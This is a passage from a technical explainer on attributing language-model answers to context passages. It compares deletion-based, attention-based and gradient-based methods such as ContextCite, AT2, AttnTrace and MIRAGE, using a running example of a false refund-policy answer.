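| 3 | 1.10 | 1.46 | 1 in 8 | 1.4% |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 1 in 32 | 36% |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.44 | 1 in 1,024 | 97% |

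ContextCite handles two copies well, giving each a weight of 2.20, whereas leave-one-out gives each a score of 0. The fitted formula is still wrong for every combination, as the next table shows.

| Copies present | True logit | Prediction of the ideal linear formula |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.20 | 3.30 |
| Either one | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| Neither | −2.20 | −1.10 |

Although the second copy adds nothing, the formula predicts that it adds as much as the first. This error is harmless here because both copies still rank above all unrelated passages.

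Each additional copy halves the weights, so they shrink much faster than Shapley values. With five copies, each has an ideal weight of 0.27, less than that of an incidental passage that always adds 0.3 to the logit. With ten copies, each has an ideal weight of 0.009, which the LASSO penalty sets to zero no matter how many deletions one makes.

With five copies of the old policy, ContextCite can also fail by chance. On average, only one random context in 32 omits all five copies, and the probability that a sample of 32 contexts includes no such case is $(31/32)^{32}$, or 36%. When that happens, the false answer has probability 0.9 in every run, so LASSO has no variation to explain and sets every weight to zero. ContextCite would then attribute the answer to no passage, although the model would not have given it without the old policy.

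In another 37% of cases, exactly one of the 32 contexts lacks all five copies, so the formula is fitted to data with only one low value. About half of the other passages are missing from that context too, so the data give no reason to attribute the low value to the copies rather than to those passages. The fit can separate the two only when several contexts lack all five copies. With 256 deletions, eight such contexts are expected, and any given unrelated passage has only a 1 in 256 chance of being absent from all eight.

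The other patterns in the refund example are less of a problem for ContextCite. In case 2, the two passages that combine each have an ideal weight of 2.20, since each matters when the other is present. Two copies of a passage get the same weight, so the shop can't tell from the weights, or from Shapley values, whether to delete one passage or both. In the mixed context, where two passages state the 45-day window and a third doubles it for members, the 45-day passages get 1.10 each and the passage on members gets 3.30. Leave-one-out and single-passage scores both miss the 45-day passages in this context. In case 3, where the model learned the false rule in training, every weight is correctly zero.

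A score near zero can therefore mean either that the model did not need the context or that the context repeats the same fact many times. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' randomly chosen examples, Llama-3-8B was given a Wikipedia article and answered that the Australian politician Robert Askin represented the Liberal Party. The highest score of any sentence in the article was 0.039. In another random example, which examined a sentence in a news summary, the highest score was 34.3. Either explanation could account for the low scores in the Askin example. The model may well have known his party from training, but an article about a party leader is also likely to mention his party repeatedly.

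### A model that allows for interactions

*ProxySPEX* found that a linear formula stops improving with more deletions before its predictions are nearly perfect, which implies that repetition and combination are not rare. The experiments included HotpotQA questions with 64 to 128 sentences of context and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For a context of 100 sentences, they used from about 1,300 to 5,300 random deletions. LASSO's accuracy levelled off, while a method that allows for interactions continued to improve and predicted the results of deletions roughly 15% to 25% better on average across four datasets. For HotpotQA, the researchers fitted both methods to perplexity, a measure on which separate effects multiply rather than add. Some of LASSO's disadvantage may come from that choice and would be smaller on the logit scale.

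ProxySPEX replaces the linear formula with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it. A tree can represent the effect of repeated passages exactly by checking whether the first copy is present, then the second, and so on, and predicting a low value only if all are absent. ProxySPEX then extracts the same kind of group weights from the fitted trees as SPEX does, using about a tenth of the model runs.

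The trees work well when the smaller groups inside an important group also matter. The researchers found this pattern in more than 80% of the cases they checked, in a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. Repeated passages also fit the pattern, because with five copies of a passage, every group of copies has a weight of the same size. But a tree, like a linear formula, can only learn what happens without any copy from runs in which all the copies are absent. ProxySPEX has an advantage partly because 1,300 random deletions include about 40 such runs.

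### The limits that Cohen-Wang and colleagues state

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear formula to fail in cases of repetition. ContextCite can also miss the source of a statement that follows from an earlier one, as with the lamp's return date. More deletions would not solve this problem, because the earlier statement stays in the input each time.

The ContextCite paper estimates that the method takes 32 times as much computation as generating the answer. This is probably too high if measured in arithmetic operations, since each run covers only about half of the context and scores a finished answer instead of writing one. For 20 passages, 32 random contexts contain about 320 passages in total, compared with 380 for leave-one-out, so ContextCite saves little. For 100 passages, the totals are about 1,600 and 9,900. The runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel, and a user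 can wait until an answer looks suspicious before starting them. Still, they take too much computation for a busy assistant to score every answer as it appears.

### Checking the fit on held-out deletions

To detect a poor linear fit, Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest keeping a few random deletions out of the fitting and testing the formula on them, for example with the LDS. If the predictions are poor, the user should not trust the scores. They don't give a threshold for poor predictions.

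This check would often miss the case of five copies. Suppose all 32 deletions used for fitting left at least one copy in place, so that every weight is zero. The formula then predicts a probability of 0.9 for every context, which is wrong only when no copy remains. A set of eight held-out deletions includes at least one such context only 22% of the time, and a set of 32 does so 64% of the time. If the set includes none, the formula predicts every held-out result perfectly.

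The LDS is undefined when all weights are zero, because it is a rank correlation and all the predictions are equal. This also happens in case 3, where zero is the correct score for every passage. In a real system, unrelated passages have small effects, and some would get small weights. If every held-out context contained a copy of the old rule, the LDS would only measure how well the formula ranked those small effects. It could then be high even though the formula had missed the cause of the answer.

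A much larger set of held-out deletions would reveal the problem. In the refund example, with ideal weights and a very large number of deletions, the LDS is 0.82 with two copies, 0.61 with three and 0.31 with five. It falls as the weights become less useful, so it would be a good warning. But the user would need hundreds of additional runs, which would be better used for the fit.

A single run with an empty context is a better test for this case. The constant $b$ is the formula's prediction for that run. If the fit has missed all five copies, the predicted probability is 0.9 and the measured one is 0.1. Even with ideal weights, the formula predicts 0.80. In case 3, the predicted and measured probabilities are both 0.9. Wang and colleagues suggest this run for detecting what a model knows from training, but it also detects sources that ContextCite has missed. It doesn't identify them, but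 the shop would know that the false answer came from its documents. It could then group passages with similar content and run ContextCite again with each group as one unit. If all five copies ended up in the same group, that group would have an ideal weight of 4.39.

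## Reading scores from attention and gradients

ContextCite runs the model on at least 32 shortened contexts for each answer. Some other methods compute their scores from a single run over the full context, using numbers that describe how the answer's tokens drew on that context. These numbers are either attention weights, which a transformer computes whenever it processes text, or gradients, which take one further computation.

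### What an attention weight measures

A transformer represents each token by a vector and updates these vectors layer by layer. In an attention layer, token $t$ takes in information from itself and the tokens before it. The network computes a query vector $q_t$ for token $t$ and a key vector $k_j$ for each token $j$ up to that point. The better a key matches the query, the larger the attention weight:

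$$\alpha_{tj} = \frac{e^{\,q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{i \le t} e^{\,q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. The weights are positive and add up to 1. Each token also has a third vector, its value vector. The network multiplies each value vector by its token's weight and adds up the results.

Each layer does this in several parallel computations, called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so every pair of tokens has 1,024 attention weights.

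A large attention weight does not guarantee a large influence. If a token's value vector is close to zero, even a weight of 0.9 passes on almost nothing. Weights are also never negative, so they don't show whether a passage made the answer more or less likely. While the model writes "90 days", some heads may put a lot of weight on the current policy page, which has a 30-day limit and makes that answer less likely. Because the weights in a head always add up to 1, they can't all fall to zero when the model answers from its training.

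### Average attention and rollout

The simplest attention score averages over all heads and layers, then adds up the weights between the tokens of a passage $s$ and the tokens of the answer $R$:

$$\text{score}(s) = \frac{1}{LH} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{t \in R} \sum_{i \in s} \alpha^{(\ell,h)}_{ti}$$

$L$ is the number of layers and $H$ the number of heads in each layer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used this score as their attention baseline for ContextCite. The score favours long passages, because small weights on many tokens add up. A passage of 200 tokens with a weight of 0.001 each scores 0.2, twice as much as a single token with a weight of 0.1. Dividing by the passage's length removes this bias, but then a long passage with one decisive word scores low.

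Average attention also misses information that reaches the answer indirectly. Suppose the old policy page contains "90" followed by a full stop, and the network has two layers with one head each. In the first layer, the full stop puts a weight of 0.8 on "90" and 0.2 on itself, while the position where the model writes its answer puts all its weight on itself. In the second layer, the answer position puts 0.6 on the full stop and 0.4 on itself. It never puts weight on "90", so "90" scores 0, even though information from "90" reached the answer position through the full stop's vector.

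Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, follows such indirect routes by multiplying the weights of successive layers. Let $A_\ell$ be the table of weights in layer $\ell$, averaged over its heads. Rollout computes

$$\tilde{A}_\ell = \left( \tfrac{1}{2} A_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2} I \right) \tilde{A}_{\ell-1}$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connection, which adds the new information to each token's old vector. In the example, the halved weights are 0.4 from the full stop to "90" and 0.3 from the answer to the full stop, so "90" gets a rollout score of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

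Despite this advantage, rollout did worse than average attention in the ContextCite experiments, possibly because it averages all heads in every layer before multiplying, so heads unrelated to the answer distort each step. The factor of one half is also an assumption, since the network may keep much more or less of a token's old vector.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

The argument over such scores began with older networks. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace examined recurrent networks, the usual architecture for text before transformers, that classified texts and answered questions. Their case against attention has two premises:

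- If attention weights show which words matter, they should agree with other measures of importance.
- If the weights explain an output, very different weights should produce a different output.

In their experiments, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights correlated poorly with gradients and other measures. They could also often change the weights greatly, for instance by shuffling them, with little effect on the output.

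Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*, mainly to the second premise. A network learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so replacing the weights for a single input tests a combination that the trained network might never produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to make nearly the same predictions with different attention. They then gave the weights from each network to a simpler model that had no other way to combine words. This model did better with the ordinary weights than with the deliberately different ones, which suggests that the ordinary weights held information about the task.

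They also argued that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation. If two sets of weights lead to the same output, neither is the only possible explanation, but each could still correctly describe how one network reached that output.

The refund example shows why the second premise is too strong. When the context contains two copies of the old rule, attention could shift from one copy to the other without changing the answer, "90 days". By Jain and Wallace's test, the attention weights would then explain nothing. But the same would be true of any score that picked out one copy, because either copy is enough to produce the answer.

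The first premise is harder to dismiss, though it depends on the choice of the other measure. Cohen-Wang and colleagues settle that choice by defining a part of the input as influential if removing it would substantially affect the output. One can then test whether attention predicts the effect of removals. Serrano and Smith ran a version of this test in 2019 and found that attention weights predicted the effect of setting a weight to zero, but that gradients predicted it better.

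For context attribution, the results depend on the model. In tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, average attention nearly matched ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but not on Phi-3-mini. Liu and colleagues saw a similar gap between Qwen 72B and Llama 70B. So someone with a new model can't know whether to trust average attention without first running some deletions, which attention was supposed to make unnecessary.

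### Learning which heads to use

Heads do different things, so an average over all of them includes many that have little to do with the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues show this with a football report and a question about the kicker Neil Rackers' shortest field goal. Phi-3.5-mini answered 21 yards and added in a second sentence that he had made three field goals, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. While the model wrote that sentence, head 4 in layer 19 put high weights on "27", "21" and "25" in the report. Two other heads, in layers 6 and 25, put their highest weights on seemingly unrelated text.

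Their method, Attribution with Attention (AT2), learns a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for each head:

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{\ell h} \, a_{\ell h}(s)$$

Here $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the total weight that the head puts on the tokens of $s$, averaged over the tokens of the answer. Training starts with equal coefficients, which give the same ranking as average attention. Coefficients can become negative, so unlike average attention, AT2 can give a passage a negative score.

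To train AT2, the researchers made 32 random deletions in each of 2,000 examples, dropping each token of the context with probability one half. They removed tokens by masking them inside the attention layers. AT2 predicts the result of each deletion by adding up the scores of the remaining tokens. Training adjusts the coefficients so that these predictions correlate as closely as possible with the measured logits.

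ContextCite also fits a linear formula to random deletions, but it learns one weight per passage and has to start again with each answer. AT2 learns one coefficient per attention head and reuses these coefficients for every answer. Training takes about 64,000 forward passes. Since ContextCite takes at least 32 per answer, AT2 requires less computation overall for more than about 2,000 answers.

After training, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights. It often has to, because FlashAttention, a common way of speeding up transformers, doesn't store the full table of weights.

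AT2 matched ContextCite's method with many deletions, and it consistently beat average attention and gradients on both the top-5 drop and the LDS. It did well even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. The largest coefficients for Phi-3.5-mini were in its middle layers, while those for Llama-3.1-8B were spread more evenly, which may explain why averaging over all layers works better on Llama.

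AT2 did about equally well whether its training examples came from the same task as the test or from Dolly 15k, a general collection of instructions. This only partly tests how well the coefficients transfer, because the training and test tasks were all ordinary summaries and questions. In later experiments with planted passages, AT2 outperformed average attention in long documents but did worse than it among passages retrieved from a large collection.

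The same approach works for a model's own reasoning. Some models write out intermediate thoughts before they answer, so the text directly before a false answer may be a thought rather than a passage. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied AT2 to both the thoughts and the context of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, again with results comparable to those from many deletions. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) extends the idea to image regions. It uses each head's attention to predict the effect of removing a region, which means 1,152 numbers per region for a model with 32 layers of 36 heads. However, the training data include only cases where the model's final answer was correct. They therefore contain no examples of the model misreading its input, when its heads might behave differently.

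### AttnTrace: top tokens and random subsets

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, keep the plain average over heads and instead change which tokens and which contexts it covers. With the default settings, AttnTrace works as follows:

1. Draw 40% of the passages at random.
2. Run the model once on these passages, the question and the original answer.
3. For each token in the passages, average its attention weight over all layers, heads and answer tokens.
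4. Score each passage by the mean of its five highest-weighted tokens.
5. Repeat this for 30 random draws and average each passage's scores, counting 0 for any draw that left it out.

The restriction to five tokens is meant to reduce noise. Wang and colleagues found that attention within a passage concentrates on a few tokens, often punctuation marks such as full stops. They suspect that the model uses these tokens to collect information from the rest of the sentence, as in the rollout example. If so, the weights on the other tokens carry little information, and averaging over all tokens hides the useful weights. In one of their tests, using five to ten tokens gave the best results.

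Drawing random subsets addresses repetition. When several passages lead to the same answer, they share the attention, and each gets less. Wang and colleagues derive an upper limit for this effect in a single head. If $m$ tokens can each lead to the answer, the largest weight among them satisfies

$$\alpha_{\max} \le \frac{1}{1 + (m-1)\, \exp\!\left( -\lVert q \rVert \sqrt{2m\lambda/d} \right)}$$

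Here $\lVert q \rVert$ is the length of the query vector, and $\lambda$ measures how much the tokens' key vectors differ. If the keys are identical, $\lambda$ is 0 and the limit is $1/m$, so with five tokens, none can get a weight above 0.2. The more the keys differ, the closer the limit is to 1.

To check this in practice, Wang and colleagues replaced unrelated passages in HotpotQA contexts with planted ones, one for one, to keep the total length the same. The highest weight on any token from the planted passages fell steadily as more of these passages were added.

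Sharing attention among copies does not by itself change the ranking within a head, because the ratio between two tokens' weights depends only on how well their keys match the query. The weights of unrelated tokens therefore shrink along with those of the copies. The harm comes from averaging over heads. For example, head A might put a total weight of 0.9 on copies of the old refund rule, while head B always puts 0.3 on an unrelated page.

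| Passage | Head A | Head B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unrelated page | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| The only copy of the old rule | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Each of five copies | 0.18 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Each of five copies, averaged over random subsets that include it | 0.42 | 0 | 0.21 |

With five copies, the unrelated page ranks above all of them. In a random subset of 40% of the passages, a copy shares the 0.9 with an average of 1.6 others instead of four, and sometimes it is the only copy left and gets the full amount. Its average rises to 0.21, and the copies rank first again. The last row assumes that each passage enters a subset independently and that head B's weight on the unrelated page stays the same.

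Drawing subsets also adds some noise. With 30 draws, AttnTrace includes a passage 12 times on average, but 9 or 15 would not be unusual. Because a passage counts as 0 in any draw that leaves it out, one that appears 15 times scores 1.7 times as high as one that appears 9 times, even if both get the same attention whenever they appear. Dividing each passage's total by its number of appearances would remove this difference.

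When two passages produce the answer only together, AttnTrace can give either one a high score even in a subset that lacks the other. This matters because only about 16% of the subsets it draws contain both. AttnTrace supplies the original answer and computes how much weight the answer's tokens put on each passage, instead of measuring whether the answer becomes unlikely. In a test with planted pairs of this kind, it found nearly all of the passages.

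Wang and colleagues mostly evaluate AttnTrace by whether it finds planted passages, but they also report a form of deletion test. They planted three copies of a text in long documents, deleted the five pieces of each document that AttnTrace ranked highest, and asked the question again. Across six types of attack, the planted answer appeared in 57–86% of cases before the deletion and 1–3% after it. Deleting five pieces therefore nearly always removed enough of the cause to stop the answer, but the test doesn't show whether deleting fewer would also have stopped it.

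The paper also measures how long each method took per answer, using Llama-3.1-8B on A100 graphics processors.

| Method | 50 retrieved passages | Long documents of about 11,000 to 18,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 0.7–0.8 s | 1.9–3.3 s |
| AT2, after training | 1.1–1.7 s | 2.5–4.0 s |
| AttnTrace | 5.8–8.5 s | 19–44 s |
| Leave-one-out | 19–33 s | 182–464 s |
| ContextCite | 102–180 s | 362–648 s |
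| TracLLM | 96–144 s | 359–645 s |

Most of AttnTrace's speed advantage over ContextCite in this comparison comes from the number of runs. The times in the table imply that ContextCite made several hundred runs per answer, while AttnTrace makes 30. AttnTrace's 30 runs on 40% of the passages cover as much text as 12 runs on the full context, and ContextCite's minimum of 32 runs on half of the passages covers as much as 16. At the speed measured for leave-one-out, those 32 runs on 50 retrieved passages would take roughly 6 to 11 seconds, about as long as AttnTrace.

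### Gradient scores

A gradient measures how the answer's log-probability responds to very small changes in the input. Each token enters the network as an embedding vector $x_i$. After a forward pass, a backward pass computes the slope of the log-probability with respect to every entry of every embedding. Several scores combine these slopes in different ways.

The gradient norm adds up the sizes of the slopes over all tokens of a passage:

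$$\sum_{i \in s} \left\lVert \nabla_{x_i} \log p(R \mid C, Q) \right\rVert_1$$

The norm in this formula is the sum of the slopes' absolute values. It measures how sensitive the answer is to any change in the passage. Like an attention weight, it doesn't show whether the passage makes the answer more or less likely.

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the corresponding entry of the embedding:

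$$\sum_{i \in s} x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} \log p(R \mid C, Q)$$

Gradient times input gives a signed score that linearly estimates how far the log-probability would fall if the passage's embeddings were set to zero. That comes closer to measuring the effect of deleting the passage, although replacing text with zero vectors is not the same as removing it. In the 2024 experiments, Cohen-Wang and colleagues nevertheless found it less effective than the gradient norm.

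A contrastive gradient explains why the model wrote one token rather than another by taking the slope of the difference between their probabilities, for example $p(\text{“90”}) - p(\text{“30”})$. Words like "refunds" and "days" make both numbers more likely, so their effects largely cancel out, leaving the words that raise the probability of "90" more than that of "30". Kayo Yin and Graham Neubig developed this approach for language models in 2022.

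All of these scores describe the slope at one point, the full context, and extending that slope to a complete deletion can give a very wrong result. Suppose a factor $z$ fades the only copy of the old refund rule from fully present ($z = 1$) to absent ($z = 0$), and that the answer's logit falls in a straight line from 2.20 to −2.20. The log-probability then has this slope:

$$\frac{d \log p}{dz} = (1 - p) \times 4.39$$

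With $p = 0.9$ at the full context, the slope is 0.44, which predicts that deleting the page lowers the log-probability by 0.44. The actual fall is 2.20. The error grows as the model becomes more certain. If the answer starts at a probability of 0.997 and still drops to 0.1 without the page, the slope predicts a fall of 0.02 instead of 2.30. The slope is small because fading the page a little hardly changes a probability near 1, even though the model relies completely on the page.

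Using the logit would remove the error in this example, but gradients would still mislead when passages repeat each other. If the context contains a second copy of the rule, slightly fading the first barely changes the answer's score on any scale. Leave-one-out has the same weakness, because both methods test one passage while all the others stay in place.

Integrated gradients, an older method, addresses the problem of certainty by averaging the slopes at many points between the full input and an empty one. In the example with one copy, the average is exactly 2.20. However, each point requires another forward and backward pass, and the model may behave erratically on partly faded embeddings because they don't correspond to any real text.

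### MIRAGE: from answer tokens to documents

Most words in an answer would be the same without the retrieved passages, so a score for the whole answer mixes relevant and irrelevant tokens. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIRAGE, a method that first finds the tokens that depend on the context and then traces only those. MIRAGE adapts PECoRE, which some of the same researchers had developed for machine translation.

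For each token $y_i$ of the answer, MIRAGE compares the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens with and without the context. The earlier part of the answer stays the same in both runs. The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

$$m_i = \sum_{w} P_{\text{ctx}}(w) \log \frac{P_{\text{ctx}}(w)}{P_{\text{no ctx}}(w)}$$

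Suppose "90" has a probability of 0.91 with the context and 0.10 without it. If we group all other tokens together, the divergence for "90" is 1.80. If each of the other five words in "Refunds are open for 90 days" has a divergence of 0.02, the mean is 0.32 and the standard deviation is 0.66. MIRAGE keeps tokens whose divergence is at least the mean plus one standard deviation, here 0.98, so it keeps only "90".

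Next, MIRAGE takes the token the model would have written without the context, perhaps "30", and computes the contrastive gradient of "90" against "30" for every context token. Both probabilities in this step come from the run with the full context. MIRAGE keeps the context tokens with the largest gradients, either the top three or the top 5%, and cites the documents that contain them. A sentence's citations include every document found for any of its tokens.

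Comparing the answer against an empty context helps when passages repeat each other, because it removes all copies of the old rule at once. Even with five copies, the comparison shows that "90" depends on the context. But the gradient step may then fail to locate the copies, because the gradient for each one is close to zero. MIRAGE cites the documents with the largest gradients, however small these are.

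The threshold has a similar limitation because it depends only on how the tokens compare with each other. If every divergence in the example were a hundred times smaller, MIRAGE would still select "90", even though the context would barely have affected that token. A fixed threshold avoids this problem, but setting one requires labelled examples.

Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE with human judgements on XOR-AttriQA, a dataset of questions in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. They used only the 1,144 of the 4,720 test examples for which the model produced the same answer that the annotators had judged, because otherwise the gradients would have been computed for a different answer.

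| Method | Requirements besides the RAG model | Average agreement with annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment check in the original languages | An 11-billion-parameter model | 68.0% |
| Entailment check after translation into English | The same model and a translation system | 84.2% |
| MIRAGE, threshold from each answer | None | 83.4% |
| MIRAGE, fixed threshold | 142 labelled examples | 86.7% |

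Both MIRAGE rows use the top 5% of context tokens. With the top three tokens instead, agreement with the annotators was 79.0% and 84.8%. This is a good result for a method that uses no second model, but the annotators judged whether a document supports the answer, not whether it caused the model to give that answer.

On longer answers, Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE with citations that the models wrote themselves, using an entailment model as the judge. With the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, F1 was 30.6 for the model's own citations and 45.6 for MIRAGE. With Llama 2 7B, it rose only from 26.0 to 27.6, because MIRAGE found more of the supporting documents but also cited more wrong ones. Neither model had been trained specifically to write citations, and both often left them out.

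In one of their examples, a document may have caused a sentence that it doesn't support. Zephyr wrote that one can prevent false alarms by entering a code on a keypad. A retrieved document said that the code stops the siren after someone has set it off. The model's own citation and the entailment check both pointed to this document, while MIRAGE cited nothing. Qi and colleagues count this in MIRAGE's favour because the document doesn't support the sentence. But Zephyr may well have produced the sentence by misreading the document, as with the misread refund policy. If so, a method for finding causes should have returned the document. Deleting the document and measuring the sentence's probability again would show whether it contributed.

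*MULTATTNATTRIB* (2026) also aims to cite sources from the network's own computation, but it uses selected attention heads and covers images as well as text. To choose the heads, it runs 90 examples with labelled evidence twice each, the second time replacing the evidence with content from another document. It gives priority to heads whose attention to those positions drops sharply after the replacement. The selected heads are then used to score all text and images in a new document in one forward pass.

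On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, this took 2.16 seconds per answer and matched the labelled evidence better than asking the model to write citations, which took 15.67 seconds. As with MIRAGE, the labels mark evidence that supports the answer. The method for choosing heads also measures only whether the evidence affects a head's attention, not whether the head affects the answer.

### Access, and the standard of comparison

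Attention and gradient scores require access to the network's internals, whereas deletion methods need only the probability of a fixed answer, which some commercial services provide.

| Score | Access | Computation for one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, ContextCite | Probability of the original answer | One forward pass per deletion |
| Average attention, rollout | Attention weights | At most one forward pass |
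| AT2 | Attention weights | Less than half the time of a forward pass, after about 64,000 passes for training |
| AttnTrace | Attention weights | 30 forward passes, each on 40% of the passages |
| Gradient norm, gradient times input | The full network, to compute slopes | One forward and one backward pass |
| MIRAGE | The full network and all next-token probabilities | Two forward passes, plus slopes for each selected answer token |

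If a closed model wrote the answer, one can give the same context and answer to an open model and use its attention instead. Wang and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B for answers from GPT-5 and other commercial models. As with AttriBoT's small models, the open model may rely on a different passage than the closed model did.

Attention weights and gradients have no built-in measure of success, so researchers call them faithful when they predict the effects of deleting passages. AT2 also learns its coefficients from deletions. This standard is sensible for someone who wants to know which passage to remove. Using it means counting passages as causes when deleting them changes the answer, and the result can depend on how many are deleted together.

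If two copies of the old refund rule are retrieved, for example, average attention can rank both above every unrelated page. That ranking achieves the largest possible top-2 drop, even though it looks like a mistake by the leave-one-out measure.

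## Answers the model already held, and what the usual metrics reward

In case 3 of the refund example, the assistant learned the false 90-day rule in training. Suppose the search also returns an old policy page that states this rule. The false answer has probability 0.9 with or without the page, so leave-one-out, Shapley values and ContextCite all give the page a score of zero, the same score they would give a page on delivery times.

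The model learned the rule in training and can state it without the context. This in-weight knowledge acts like another copy of the passage, but deleting text from the context can't remove it, so testing more combinations of passages doesn't help.

### What a score of zero leaves open

A page can score zero because it has nothing to do with the answer, or because the model didn't need it. Someone who only wants to know whether the page changed the answer can ignore the difference, because in both cases deleting it would leave the customer with the same false answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues take this view. They want a method to attribute an answer to no part of the context if the model answered from its training, though they concede that users may be surprised when a supporting sentence scores low.

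The difference matters to someone who wants to know whether the page's content accounts for the answer. The shop has good reasons to find the old policy page, which contains the same error as the answer. Customers can read the page themselves. If the shop switches to a model that never learned the rule, the new model may take it from the page and give the same false answer, even though the page scored zero with the earlier model.

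Trinh and colleagues make a similar distinction between the effect of a passage's text and the role of the knowledge in it. They argue that a low score doesn't guarantee a low contribution when the model has already learned what the passage says. To measure what the page's content could do, one needs a second model that never learned the rule. Suppose such a model would follow the page whenever the page is in the context:

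| Probability of the false answer | Page absent | Page present |
|---|---|---|
| Model that never learned the rule | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Model that learned the rule | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Deleting the page lowers the probability by 0.8 in the first model and doesn't change it in the second. If we count the training as another player in the Shapley calculation, the page and the training each receive a credit of 0.4. The shop can't run this calculation because it has no copy of its model without the rule. Experimenters can get both models by starting with one that lacks the knowledge and teaching that knowledge to a copy.

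### Teaching a model the passages

Trinh and colleagues did this in July 2026 with Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. They built a dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, from 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. Each question comes with six passages, three from a collection that the researchers also used for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new text) and three from a collection that they left out of it. They used GPT-4o to help select the passages and to join them into one document, with markers showing where each part came from.

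They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged. They then asked the questions without any passages to check that the models had learned the material. Accuracy rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B.

The study compares ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley. Its version of TracLLM leaves out the Shapley values and subtracts the answer's no-context log-probability from each single-passage score. In case 3, this version would score every passage zero, whereas the original gives 0.9 to the passages it returns.

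Trinh and colleagues use four measures:

- **Selection quality** is the geometric mean of sufficiency and necessity, as defined earlier, for the model before fine-tuning. It is high if the top-ranked passages alone preserve the accuracy gained from the context and if deleting them removes that gain.
- **Ranking agreement** compares how a method ranks the passages before and after fine-tuning.
- **The combined score** is the harmonic mean of selection quality and ranking agreement, so a method needs both to do well.
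- **Source separation** measures how well a method can tell the passages used in fine-tuning from the others.

### How far the rankings changed

Ranking agreement uses rank-biased overlap. If $A_d$ and $B_d$ are the top $d$ passages in the two rankings, then

$$\text{agreement} = (1-\rho) \sum_{d \ge 1} \rho^{\,d-1} \, \frac{|A_d \cap B_d|}{d}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the setting used in the main results, agreement on the top passage counts for half of the score, agreement on the top two counts for a quarter, and so on. Identical rankings score 1. Swapping only the top two passages lowers the score to 0.5. Two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.32 on average.

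The measured values ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, and the lowest were barely above what random rankings would give. The table shows the results for the two Qwen models, with selection quality for the three highest-ranked passages.

| Method | Qwen3-8B: agreement | Qwen3-8B: selection quality | Qwen3-32B: agreement | Qwen3-32B: selection quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
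| TokenShapley | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| AttriBoT | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| TracLLM | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.66 |

TracLLM had the best selection quality in seven of nine combinations of model and number of passages, but its rankings were among the least stable. After fine-tuning, the scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM tended to fall. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly, because it compares the model's internal vectors instead of measuring the answer's probability.

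Trinh and colleagues treat low agreement as a weakness because fine-tuning doesn't change the passages. On a causal reading, however, a passage's score should fall once the model has learned its content, because the answer then depends less on the passage. If all six scores fall close to zero, tiny differences determine their order, and agreement will be near the random level even if every score is accurate. A method could also get perfect agreement by ignoring the model and ranking passages by how closely their words match the answer. The researchers acknowledge that consistent rankings are not necessarily faithful, which is why they combine agreement with selection quality.

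### How much accuracy the passages added

Sufficiency and necessity are both ratios whose denominator is the gain in accuracy from providing the full context instead of no context. When this gain is small, a few answers can change the ratios a lot. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B answered 53.8% of the questions correctly without passages, so the gain could not exceed 46.2 percentage points.

The actual gain was probably far smaller. For Qwen3-8B, all 24 values of sufficiency and necessity match multiples of 1/43 to two decimals. For example, 0.21 is 9/43 and 0.86 is 37/43. This pattern is very unlikely to be a coincidence, and it would arise if the passages had added a net 43 correct answers, a gain of 2.2 percentage points over all 1,987 questions.

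Each answer then changes a ratio by 0.023. TracLLM's lead over TokenShapley in the table, 0.65 to 0.53, comes from six answers in one ratio and four in the other. TokenShapley leads on the combined scores, 0.47 to 0.45, but this gap depends on about five answers. TracLLM's lead in selection quality is more credible because it recurs across models, but small differences between the other methods mean little.

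Selection quality also rewards passages that help the model answer correctly. A passage that misleads the model lowers accuracy, so a method that ranks it first would score lower, even though someone investigating a false answer needs that passage ranked first. Replacing accuracy with the false answer's probability would solve this, except in case 3, where the ratios are undefined.

### Telling known passages from new ones

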